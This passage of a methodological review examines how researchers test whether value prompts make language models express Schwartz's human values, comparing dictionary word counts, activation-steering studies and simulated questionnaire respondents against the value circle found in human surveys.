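Readers therefore can't use the paper to check whether the error in the benevolence–caring score also affected the scores for the names, where three values missed. The published concept validity scores for those values are 0.34 for interpersonal conformity and 0.29 each for stimulation and universalism–concern. If these were also calculated from the highest count, the true scores are lower. Even if all three were zero, the mean for the names would be 0.37, so the general finding doesn't depend on them. Fischer and colleagues posted their code and data online, which may make a full check possible.

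There is a smaller problem with the reported hits across replies. A hit here means that a value's words are more common in replies about that value than in replies about anything else. Fischer and colleagues report that all the portraits met this test, but the portraits of benevolence–dependability produced 82 conformity words, while those of interpersonal conformity produced 79. The claim holds if the two forms of conformity count as one value, because the portraits about following rules produced 293. However, the paper treats the two forms separately when it lists exceptions among the definitions.

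These errors do not change the main result, but they affect the weakest cases. The word counts are therefore a better starting point than the published scores for finding which values a model handles badly.

### Similar tests on other models

Most later research on value prompts has not measured vocabulary. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), for example, cites the experiment as earlier work on prompting but gives models questionnaires about values and behaviour. The closest comparisons come from studies that count words for moral concerns rather than for Schwartz's values.

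*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Research on Americans has found that liberals appeal mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly. Simmons tested whether models reproduce this difference when prompted with a political identity.

Each prompt described a situation, gave the model a liberal or conservative identity, and told it to explain why the action was moral or immoral. Combining 3,000 situations with two identities and two verdicts made 12,000 prompts. Simmons gave them to three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families and one from Meta's OPT family, and limited each reply to 64 tokens, or about 50 words.

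Simmons then calculated each foundation's share of all the moral words in a reply, using the same formula as concept validity. But he compared pairs of replies whose prompts differed only in the political identity. Suppose three of the liberal reply's six moral words are care words, and two of the conservative reply's eight are. The shares are 0.50 and 0.25, so the liberal identity raised the share of care words by 0.25. If the situation itself prompts care words, both replies will contain them and the effect largely cancels out. Comparing the two replies also avoids having to assume a chance level.

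Simmons repeated the analysis with three word lists. Across four models, five foundations and three lists, 49 of the 60 average differences were in the direction expected from research on people. The other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the models adjusted their moral vocabulary to the identity, but the 60 results are not independent, because Simmons scored the same replies with all three lists and a higher share for one foundation always means a lower share for others.

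The prompts also differ usefully from those of Fischer and colleagues because "liberal" and "conservative" do not name a moral foundation, so the model had to connect each label to moral foundations itself. But the test depends on a stereotype of each group, which a model could reproduce without representing any individual liberal or conservative well.

In another experiment, Simmons checked whether one of the GPT-3.5 models used moral words that suited the situation. For all five moral foundations, the model used more of a foundation's words when the situation clearly involved that foundation. But its word choices were generally further from the human consensus than an individual person's were.

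A study of more recent models shows how much a simple word list can miss. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek V-3 and Grok 3, 90 short descriptions of acts that each violate one of six moral foundations (the usual five and liberty). The models rated how wrong each act was and justified the rating in one sentence. Five rounds produced 2,700 sentences.

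Oliver and colleagues then tried to identify the violated foundation from the words in each sentence. A list of keywords gave the intended answer in 56.0% of cases, and a larger list with a score for each word gave it in 56.7%. Both results are well above what guessing among six foundations would achieve. In the remaining cases, the model may have written about the wrong foundation, or the sentence may have contained no listed word. Oliver and colleagues also note that the larger list has gaps and cannot handle negation or idioms.

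They report 88.1% accuracy after adding a trained classifier, but this figure is inflated. Their procedure automatically counted 1,903 sentences as correct because their keywords already matched the intended foundation, and used the classifier only for the remaining 797. For the overall figure to reach 88.1%, the classifier must have got about 60% of those 797 right. The number of accepted sentences is also hard to reconcile with the keyword result, since 1,903 is 70% of the 2,700 sentences and the keyword result was 56%.

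Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, compared scoring tools before studying how 12 models edit moral texts. They tested the tools on 80,700 tweets, Reddit posts and news texts that people had labelled with at least one moral foundation. A tool that used only a word list matched the human labels for 1,199 texts (1.5%). A tool that combined a word list with information about words of similar meaning matched 5.9%, and two trained classifiers each matched about 13%. All of these rates are low, but the researchers chose a classifier because the word list did much worse.

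Word lists are even harder to use in languages other than English. *One Model, Many Morals* used machine translation to convert an English list of moral words into five other languages. It checked the results by translating them back into English and measuring how similar their meanings were to the originals, with 1 as a perfect match. The average ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic. A low count of moral words in Arabic text could therefore reflect a poor translation of the list, even if the model followed its prompt.

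Studies of personality prompts offer a way to examine vocabulary without a fixed word list. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) compares texts by giving extra weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest. For each text, the researchers found the five most similar texts and checked what level of the trait the prompts for those five had specified. Claude Haiku and GPT-4 Omni wrote the most consistent texts, and their vocabulary varied with the level of the trait. This method can detect words that no expert thought to list, but it cannot show that the words suit the trait.

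Prompts seem to affect what a text is about much more than how its sentences are built. In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote life stories based on the personality profiles of 290 people. Emotionality scores correlated at 0.74 with the vulnerability expressed in the stories, and agreeableness scores correlated at 0.58 with warmth. Sentence length, word count and paragraph structure were almost unrelated to personality. If value prompts work the same way, counting content words is more promising than measuring style.

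Recent studies that still count words tend to use other measures as well. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) combines an established word-counting program with a trained classifier and a model judge, because word counts ignore the context of a conversation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tell their model judge to disregard the names of values. The judge rates a text from 1 to 6 on each of the 19 values, based only on the text's recommendations, actions, trade-offs and reasoning. A text that merely names a value should usually get a 1 or 2. An essay that repeats "security" in every sentence would score highly on Fischer and colleagues' measure, but this judge should give it a low rating unless it also recommends something that makes people safer.

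## Does a match show more than repetition of the prompt's words?

A model told to elaborate on "security" will almost certainly write "security", and the Personal Values Dictionary includes that word in its security list. A high count may therefore reflect repetition of the prompt. Suppose a reply contains 20 dictionary words, nine of them from the security list, so its concept validity is 9/20, or 0.45. If six of the nine are the word "security" itself, excluding them lowers the score to 3/14, or 0.21.

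### Repetition in ChatGPT's replies

ChatGPT repeated some of the words in its prompts. When Fischer and colleagues gave it only the names of values, the most common dictionary words in its replies were "social", "security", "society" and "power". "Security" and "power" were among the names it had been given. The scores for these two values also suggest repetition. When the prompts used names instead of portraits, discriminant validity rose from 0.59 to 0.74 for security and from 0.45 to 0.64 for power. None of the other eight values' scores rose by more than 0.09, and five fell.

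The portraits offer a better test because they contain few dictionary words to repeat. According to the paper's supplement, the three achievement portraits contain one word from the achievement list. The 15 replies to them contain 179 words from the list, or about 12 each. A reply of about 200 words is unlikely to repeat one word 12 times, so most of the achievement vocabulary must have come from the model.

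The results for the two forms of benevolence support the same conclusion. Their portraits contain four and seven benevolence words, but the replies contain almost equal numbers, 253 and 256. The results for conformity are less clear. The portraits about following rules contain five conformity words and their replies contain 293, while the portraits about not upsetting people contain one and their replies contain 79. The prompts' wording may have caused this gap, or the dictionary may have more words for rules than for tact.

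Value names alone scored about as well as full portraits, so Fischer and colleagues argue that a few core concepts are enough for the model to generate coherent text about a value. They also mapped the values using only the dictionary words in the portraits themselves, and the map did not reproduce the value circle.

Neither result rules out the possibility that the model is only repeating the prompt's words. A prompt that gives only a value's name is the most open to this explanation, since the name is all there is to repeat. The map's failure to show the circle is also weak evidence, because the 57 portraits contain only two to 14 words from each list. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that these low counts may explain the failure.

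A match could also occur because a value's name makes the model more likely to write words that usually accompany it. A model that writes "lock", "alarm" and "danger" after reading "security" is not repeating its prompt, but it may not be favouring security either. Word counts cannot show whether a model favours a value or is only writing words associated with it, so some researchers have looked at what happens inside a model.

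### Finding a value inside a model

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (ICML 2026), Han, Lim and colleagues compared the values a model expresses when prompted to with those it expresses unprompted. If a value prompt only makes a model repeat the prompt's words, its effect inside the model should have little in common with unprompted expression.

They worked mainly with three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. As such a model processes each token (a word or part of one), every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers. The researchers looked for a consistent difference between the activations for replies that express a value and those for replies that don't:

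1. They collected 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots.
2. The model answered them once without a value instruction and once with an instruction such as "You value Stimulation", followed by a definition.
3. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. In a check on 300 items, it agreed with human readers 91.5% of the time.
4. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each reply. They then took the average for replies that expressed the value and subtracted the average for those that didn't.

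The result is a value direction. If the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) with the value and (3, 1) without it, the direction would be (2, 1). Each value has two directions, one from the unprompted replies and one from the prompted replies.

To find out what each direction adds, Han and colleagues removed its overlap with the other. For an unprompted direction *u* and a prompted direction *p*, the calculation is:

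remainder of *u* = *u* − (*u*·*p* ÷ *p*·*p*) × *p*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the directions *u* and *p* are (2, 1) and (3, 0), then *u*·*p* is 6 and *p*·*p* is 9, so the overlap is two thirds of *p*, or (2, 0). Subtracting it from *u* leaves a remainder of (0, 1). Subtracting from *p* its overlap with *u* instead leaves a remainder of (0.6, −1.2).

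They also calculated a shared axis for each value, the single line that best fits both directions. In the example, this line lies between the directions (2, 1) and (3, 0).

### What each part does

The researchers then added a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it answered, a technique called steering. The model received no value instruction, so it could not repeat a value's name from one. It rated the questionnaire portraits from 1 to 6. In a separate test, it responded to them in its own words, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 10. The table shows the average change over the ten values for Qwen2.5-7B in English.

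| Direction added | Questionnaire | Free-form answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Remainder of unprompted | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Remainder of prompted | +1.31 | +0.52 |

When the overlap between the prompted and unprompted directions is removed, what remains of the unprompted direction has little effect on the questionnaire, while what remains of the prompted direction keeps more than half of its effect. Prompting therefore adds something that unprompted expression lacks. But in free-form answers, the two remainders do about equally well. One explanation is that a model can raise its questionnaire score by being more compliant, whereas a free-form answer needs relevant content. Llama-3.1-8B fits this explanation less well, because at the same steering strength its prompted remainder had a larger effect than its unprompted one both on the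 questionnaire (+1.75 against +0.06) and in free-form answers (+0.35 against −0.03).

Han and colleagues tested the shared part by amplifying individual neurons, units that each add a fixed pattern to the activations. They compared neurons whose patterns lie close to the shared axis with neurons specific to prompted or unprompted expression. In Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying the shared neurons raised questionnaire scores in English by 1.28, compared with 0.66 for the prompted neurons and 0.03 for the unprompted ones. The order was the same in Llama-3.1-8B. In the smallest model, all three groups had about the same effect.

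Steering also changed behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that scores a player's choices for power-seeking and ethical violations. Adding the prompted power direction to Qwen2.5-7B raised power-seeking by 11.3%, and adding the prompted benevolence direction lowered it by 3.1%. The unprompted directions had effects of the same kind. This is some of the best evidence that a match is more than repetition of the prompt's words, because repeating the word "power" does not make a model's choices in a game more power-seeking. But the researchers added whole directions, so the result does not show which part of each direction changed the behaviour.

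### A value circle among the activations

If the shared axes capture what values mean, compatible values should have similar axes. Han and colleagues drew the ten axes as a map, fitted it to Schwartz's circle by Procrustes rotation, and scored the fit, with 1 being perfect. They compared this score with the scores for random directions and for the same axes with the value labels shuffled.

| Model | Level | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
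| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four groups | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Four groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Four groups | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ten values | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ten values | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten values | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

The four higher-order groups have a fit of 0.6 to 0.7, which the paper calls strong alignment. This suggests that the shared part has structured meaning, since a keyword for each value would not obviously put benevolence near universalism and far from achievement. But random directions also score above 0.5, because rotating and resizing four points can bring almost any arrangement fairly close to another, and the margins of error for the shared axes and the random directions overlap in all three models. For the ten separate values, only Qwen2.5-7B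 is clearly better than random directions.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Steering Geometry*. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral. The questions cover Schwartz's 19 values plus objectivity, which makes 190 pairs of values. For each pair, they compared how similar the two values' directions are with how close the values are on the circle. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that pairs closer together on the circle always have more similar directions.

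The result depended on how they computed the directions. Four of their methods start from differences in activations, as Han and colleagues' method does. These gave correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 in Qwen3.5-9B before instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Three other methods, which adjust a direction to make the model prefer the value-laden answer, gave correlations of 0.03 to 0.12, which are hard to tell from zero.

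Both kinds of direction nevertheless worked for steering. The activation-based methods raised the share of value-laden choices by 9 to 12 percentage points, and the others raised it by 6 to 10. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four activation-based methods had a much larger lead over the others. A direction can therefore make a model choose the right answers through a shortcut that ignores how values relate to one another. Abootorabi and colleagues also found that directions closer to the circle had more of the side effects the theory predicts. Steering towards one value made the model favour compatible values and avoid opposing ones, which there would be no reason to expect if the model were only repeating the value's name.

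The researchers tested whether wording explained the difference between the two kinds of method by having another model paraphrase every question and answer. The difference remained, so the original phrasing did not cause it. But a paraphrase about safety may still contain the word "safe", so the test does not rule out shared vocabulary. The circular pattern was also weaker after instruction tuning, with the highest correlation falling from 0.51 to 0.33. Chatbots are instruction-tuned, so the 0.51 figure does not apply to them.

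### Stock words and compliance

The part specific to prompting looks more like repetition of the prompt's words. Han and colleagues calculated which words each direction makes more likely in Qwen2.5-7B. For achievement, the prompted direction promotes "success", "excellence" and "goals", while the unprompted one promotes "target", "data", "development" and "project". Removing the overlap between the two directions makes the contrast sharper. For security, what remains of the prompted direction mostly promotes "security" and "safety" in various spellings, and Chinese words for the same ideas.

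The researchers measured this concentration with normalised entropy, which is 0 if a direction promotes a single word and 1 if it promotes all words equally. The entropy was 0.141 for prompted directions and 0.313 for unprompted ones.

Directions computed from English replies also raised questionnaire scores in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. This suggests that they represent more than English vocabulary, but it does not prove that they represent a value's meaning. In Korean, the prompted remainder alone raised scores by 1.96, while the unprompted remainder lowered them by 0.58. About a fifth of the words that the prompted remainder promotes most are not English, and some of these are Chinese. The directions could therefore be raising scores in other languages by promoting translations of stock words.

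Prompted directions also made replies less varied, as measured by the share of two-word sequences that were distinct. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 0.40 with the unprompted remainder and 0.20 with the prompted remainder. The gap was 0.03 or less in the other two models. Without steering, the share in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.418 with a value instruction in the prompt and 0.439 without one. Value prompts seem to narrow a model's language, but usually not by much.

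Prompting also adds something similar for each value. Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted direction from its prompted counterpart and compared the ten differences. Their average similarity was 0.476, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The researchers interpret the common part as a mechanism that strengthens compliance with instructions. Adding it improved two models' accuracy in following an instruction about grammatical gender in translation, from 0.40 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.46 to 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test of formatting and similar constraints, Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.15, so the mechanism does not improve instruction following in general.

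Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used prompts to locate values, in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*. They found that fewer than 0.4% of neurons are related to values, mostly in the middle layers, and that editing more of these neurons raised the model's value scores further. But their prompts instructed the model to express values, so some of the neurons may instead help the model follow instructions or produce stock vocabulary. Higher scores after editing don't show whether they do, because Han and colleagues also raised questionnaire scores with the prompted remainder.

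Explanations of single neurons also leave it unclear whether a match shows more than repetition of the prompt's words. Han and colleagues had a language model describe the texts that activate each neuron most. One neuron specific to security when the model is prompted with that value responds to warnings and threats, which is consistent with the model using stock words for security. But only 5% to 9% of the neurons they selected had a recognisable connection to values, and the descriptions of neurons for achievement without a prompt include biomedical terms and Wikipedia formatting.

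### Controls for echo

The most direct control is to keep the value's words out of the prompt. Han and colleagues did this by rewriting questionnaire portraits as instructions about behaviour. Their example for achievement begins "You tend to seek out difficult tasks" and never uses the word "achievement". They computed new directions for Qwen2.5-7B from the replies and repeated the tests.

| Direction from | Distinct two-word sequences | Entropy of promoted words |
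| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprompted replies | 0.346 | 0.313 |
| Prompts that name the value | 0.280 | 0.141 |
| Prompts that describe behaviour | 0.348 | 0.159 |

The paper concludes that prompted directions concentrate on a narrow vocabulary even without the value's name, and the entropy supports this. Literal repetition therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the model must associate the described behaviour with a small set of words, which requires some recognition of what the behaviours have in common. The paper describes the recovery in variety as slight, but it is complete on this measure and more than half complete on most of the others, so much of the monotony did come from naming the value.

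Even this control is imperfect, because the achievement example later mentions "accomplishments", a word that the prompted remainder for achievement promotes. Researchers could avoid such overlap by checking each prompt against the dictionary before using it. The table lists this control and four others, with the results that would distinguish repetition from expression.

| Control | Result if the model only repeats words | Result if it expresses the value |
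| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the prompt's words, in all their forms, out of the count | The intended value loses its lead | Other words for the value keep it in front |
| Forbid the model to use those words | The reply drifts off topic or swaps in synonyms | The reply still recommends or describes things that serve the value |
| Describe the value through behaviour, without dictionary words | The intended value no longer ranks first | The intended value still ranks first |
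| Ask for an argument against the value | The reply repeats the word without taking a side | The reply uses the word but clearly opposes the value |
| Hide value names from the judge | The rating falls sharply | The rating hardly changes |

Leaving the prompt's words out of the count is the easiest of these options because it needs no new replies. Fischer and colleagues do not report such a count, but anyone could make one from the data they posted. To keep the comparison fair, the same words would have to be removed from the replies to all the other prompts. The result would be a cautious estimate, since a good essay on security has legitimate reasons to use the word "security".

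Banning words changes the task. The instruction has to list the banned words, which may make the model more likely to use them, and a model that can express the value may still fail because it is bad at avoiding words. Comparing its replies with replies to a neutral prompt that bans the same words would help to separate difficulty avoiding words from difficulty expressing the value.

A judge that reads for meaning can still be influenced by vocabulary, even when instructed to look past it, as in Han and colleagues and Poole and Jahanbakhsh. Han and colleagues also tested steering on 2,973 dilemmas written to avoid naming the value, such as whether a team leader should ask a struggling colleague to work overtime. The judge tended to prefer steered replies to these dilemmas over unsteered ones. When three other models repeated the judging, agreement between the judges was only moderate (about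 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but the general trends were the same.

Researchers can check a judge by inserting "security" or "tradition" into neutral replies and seeing whether the ratings rise. They can also measure a model's choices instead of using a judge. *BACH-V* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give a model the same scenario many times and record how adding a value direction changes the probability of each option. The options should not contain the value's name, or the model could again succeed by matching words.

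## Do value-prompted outputs reproduce the structure found in human surveys?

If a value prompt does more than make a model use words associated with that value, it should also affect values the prompt never mentions. People who value security highly also tend to value tradition and care little about stimulation. A model prompted only to answer as someone who values security should therefore rate tradition high and stimulation low.

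Researchers have looked for the structure found in human surveys both in models' questionnaire answers and in the text they write. Rozen and colleagues had models fill in the PVQ-RR, a values questionnaire, and treated each completed copy as one respondent. They checked whether respondents who rate one value high also rate its neighbours on the value circle high. Fischer and colleagues checked whether texts in which ChatGPT used many words for one value also contained many words for its neighbours.

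Generated text and questionnaire answers can show different value structures. An essay in favour of independence may keep mentioning obedience as a contrast, so words for opposing values can appear together, but a respondent who gave both values a 6 would be unusual. Rozen and colleagues similarly argue that a text can present both sides of a dilemma, whereas people tend to settle such conflicts over time. The circular structure of human values comes from questionnaires, so simulated respondents offer a more direct comparison than essays do.

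### Six models fill in the questionnaire

Rozen and colleagues presented their study at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2, all of which date from 2023 or 2024. Each model answered the 57 items 300 times with each of five prompts:

- The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions.
- The names prompt added a title and surname, such as "Ms. Rios".
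- The demographic prompt added an age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- The persona prompt added a character sketch of two or three sentences that the model had written earlier.
- The value anchor added a short description of one value.

The researchers ran everything at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls randomness, so a model nearly always picks its most probable answer at 0 and varies its answers more at 0.7.

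The first test compared the models' value rankings with the human ranking from Schwartz and Cieciuch. Many combinations of model and prompt had a rank correlation above 0.8, and the value anchors had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. The clearest failure was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which ranked obedience to rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for close others 18th, where people rank it first.

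A model can reach a correlation of 0.8 with the human ranking by getting only the broad order right. Suppose it sorts the values into three groups: the six that people rank highest, the ten in the middle, and tradition and the two forms of power at the bottom. If it orders the values within each group at random, its ranking will still correlate with the human one at 0.82 on average. The scores therefore show that the models get the broad order right, but give little evidence about how well they order the values in the middle.

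However, models shouldn't be expected to score perfectly, since human surveys also differ from one another. When Rozen and colleagues compared their human benchmark with rankings from the European Social Survey, which uses representative samples, the correlation was 0.79.

The six models also depart from the human ranking in similar ways. With value anchors at temperature 0, four rank tolerance first and two rank it third, while people rank it sixth. All six rank the protection of nature above its human position of 12th, and five rank hedonism below its human position of ninth. If the anchors cover all the values about equally, their effects should largely cancel out in the average, so these leanings probably come from the models rather than the prompts.

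### How well the maps match

Rozen and colleagues then correlated the 19 values across the 300 respondents in each condition, drew a map from the correlations and fitted it to the human map by Procrustes rotation. The table shows the remaining misfit, the sum of the squared distances between matching points, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Temperature | Basic | Names | Demographic | Persona | Value anchor |
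| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
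| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | none | 0.23 | none | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The paper also reports that the maps from value anchors correlate with the human map at 0.87 to 0.95. These correlations appear to express the same result as the misfits on a different scale. If *r* is the correlation between the coordinates of matching points and the human map has a total size of 1, the misfit should be 1 − *r*². Misfits of 0.10 and 0.23 then give correlations of 0.95 and 0.88.

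Converting between misfit and correlation lets us compare the misfits with the level expected by chance. *A Note on Procrustean Fittings of Noisy Configurations* (Borg and Mair, 2022) fitted random maps to each other and found an average correlation of 0.366 for maps with 13 points and 0.190 for maps with 50. For maps with 19 points, the average correlation should be about 0.30, which corresponds to a misfit of about 0.9.

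By that standard, Gemini's score of 0.87 with the basic prompt at temperature 0 is no better than a random map's, and neither are GPT-4's two scores. Gemini's score of 0.11 with a value anchor indicates a close match.

The basic prompt could fail even if these models have the relations between values right. A map of those relations needs respondents who differ, and 300 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 are close to one respondent counted 300 times. Rozen and colleagues report that answers to the basic prompt either hardly varied or were inconsistent across items for the same value. For Gemma 2 27B, some values had the same score in every run, so their correlations couldn't be calculated.

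Value anchors gave the best map in most conditions. At temperature 0.7, however, the demographic prompt did slightly better for Gemma 2 27B, with a misfit of 0.15 against 0.17 for value anchors, and the persona prompt did equally well for GPT-4. Names did almost as well as value anchors for Gemma 2 9B at the same temperature (0.12 against 0.11).

This last result is important because the circle appeared even though a surname doesn't mention any value. Gemma's answers must have varied from run to run in a way that kept compatible values together. The variation may come from stereotypes about gender and ethnicity, since the surnames belonged to five ethnic groups, or from chance differences in early answers that influenced later ones. But names did much worse than anchors in Gemini and both Llama models, so the result does not hold for models in general.

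### How one anchor moves all the values

To find out why anchors work so well, Rozen and colleagues measured how far each of the 19 values was from the anchored value around the circle, then averaged the scores at each distance over all the anchors. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours almost as high, and the values opposite it lowest. Plotted against distance, the scores resemble a sine curve in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

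A simplified example shows how this wave produces a circle. Four simulated respondents are each anchored to one of four values, arranged in their order around the circle. Anchoring raises a respondent's score on that value by two points, lowers the score on the opposite value by two, and leaves the other two scores unchanged.

| Respondent's anchor | Stimulation | Power | Tradition | Benevolence |
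| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulation | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Power | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Tradition | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The columns for stimulation and tradition are exact opposites, so these two values correlate at −1, as do power and benevolence. Every other pair correlates at 0. A map that places the two values in each negatively correlated pair furthest apart is a square with the values in the right order.

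The same holds for 19 values. If each respondent's scores follow a perfect wave and the anchors are evenly spread, the correlation between two values equals the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart correlate at 0, and opposites correlate at close to −1. The circular map then follows mathematically from the wave, so the two results are not independent evidence.

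The prompt mentions one value, and the model has to work out how a person who holds it would rate the other 18. The wave is evidence that the model does this, because repeating the prompt's words would raise the anchored value but would not give the others a graded order. However, the published curve averages over all the anchors, so it could hide a few that behave differently.

### The map from ChatGPT's words

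Fischer and colleagues worked from a table of word counts instead of survey responses. The table had one row for each of 17 narrower values in the prompts and one column for each of the ten dictionary lists. They correlated the columns, so two lists count as close if the same prompts produce many words from both. They then drew a map from these correlations and rotated it towards the theoretical circle.

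Universalism is next to benevolence on the circle, so portraits with more universalism words should also have more benevolence words. Across the 17 prompts, universalism word counts in the portraits have a rank correlation of about 0.42 with benevolence word counts but 0.57 with security word counts. One likely reason is that the dictionary assigns "protect" to universalism, and texts about safety are also likely to use that word.

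The table gives the published results for the three sets of prompts.

| Score | Portraits | Definitions | Names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall congruence | 0.918 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| Alienation | 0.398 | 0.359 | 0.371 |
| Congruence on the first dimension | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Congruence on the second dimension | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Fischer and colleagues describe the overall similarity as acceptable, since researchers usually require a congruence of at least 0.85. But that threshold is far too low for the overall score, because of how the score works. For each pair of values, let *a* be the distance between them on one map and *b* the distance on the other. Borg and Mair give the formula for the congruence *c*:

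*c* = sum of (*a* × *b*) ÷ √(sum of *a*² × sum of *b*²)

Distances are never negative, so every pair of values adds to the score, even if the maps disagree about it. Suppose the three pairs formed by three values are 3, 4 and 5 apart on one map, and 5, 4 and 3 apart on the other. The closest pair on one map is the most distant on the other, but the congruence is still (15 + 16 + 15) ÷ 50, or 0.92, about the same as for ChatGPT's texts.

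Alienation adds no evidence beyond *c*, because it is calculated as √(1 − *c*²). For the portraits, √(1 − 0.918²) is 0.397, which matches the reported 0.398 apart from rounding. Borg and Mair also warn that alienation can make maps look more alike than they are, because unrelated maps score only about 0.58 on a measure that seems to run up to 1.

Borg and Mair found that random maps reach a congruence of 0.813 with 100 points and 0.818 with 15,000. They give no figure for ten points, but their formula gives an average congruence of 0.89, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, when ten values are evenly spaced around a circle and their labels are shuffled. If the points are scattered over a disc instead, the average is about 0.85.

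ChatGPT's scores of 0.918 to 0.933 are above all these averages, so its texts probably contain some of the predicted structure. But if the text map is as round as the theoretical one, the scores are only 28% to 41% of the way from a shuffled circle to a perfect match. Borg and Mair recommend comparing every such score with the results for random maps, but Fischer and colleagues did not do this.

The scores for the separate dimensions are more informative. They compare coordinates, which can be negative, so a value on the wrong side of the map lowers the score. Only one of the six scores, the one for the definitions on the first dimension, reaches 0.85. The human groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied averaged above 0.9 on both dimensions, although that study used 19 values and questionnaire answers.

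ChatGPT's map puts universalism near security and conformity, which also have a social focus. For the portraits and names, it swaps self-direction with hedonism, both of which concern the individual. The map therefore seems to separate social values from personal ones, but not values that express growth from those that protect against threat. Word counts reproduce at most about half of the circle's structure, while questionnaire answers from anchored models reproduce nearly all of it.

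### Could the design produce the circle?

Anchored models might match the structure in human surveys well for several reasons other than understanding how values relate. One is that the anchors supply the answers to the questionnaire. Rozen and colleagues took the anchors from a different questionnaire to avoid this, but some closely paraphrase PVQ-RR items. For example, the anchor for interpersonal conformity is "making sure you never upset or annoy others", and one PVQ-RR item is about never annoying anyone.

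A paraphrase like this can explain why the anchored value scores highest, but not the rest of the wave, because only three of the 57 items measure that value. Similar wording might explain the rest, since neighbouring values are often described in similar terms. A model could rate each item by how much it resembles the anchor, without modelling what a person who cares about rules is like. Researchers could test this with anchors and items that share no words, or with items that sound similar but measure opposing values.

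The paper's list of anchors also swaps two labels by mistake. It labels the description about money and possessions as power through dominance, and the description about getting others to do what you want as power through resources. The two values are next to each other on the circle, so the swap can hardly have affected the map.

A more serious problem is that the anchors spread respondents evenly around the circle and push each one toward a single value, whereas real people combine priorities, and many differ only slightly from the average. The simulated population could therefore have much stronger correlations than any human sample and still produce the same map, because multidimensional scaling can preserve the order of the correlations while losing their strength, and Procrustes rotation adjusts the map's size.

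Rozen and colleagues reply that no prompt told the models how to answer about all the values. This answers the suspicion that the researchers put the circle in themselves, but it doesn't show that the respondents resemble a population. That would require correlations about as strong as in people and respondents who vary as much. The results for names and demographic details in the Gemma models are better evidence on this point, because those prompts don't assign anyone a value.

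The models may also have drawn their answers from published psychology. Schwartz's questionnaires and theory are widely available, so the training data probably included both. A values questionnaire has no correct answers to memorise, but textbooks explain which values are compatible, and a model could apply that explanation to the items. Rozen and colleagues did not test whether the models did this. The failure of the basic prompt doesn't rule it out, since even a model that knew the theory perfectly would produce no map if all its respondents answered alike.

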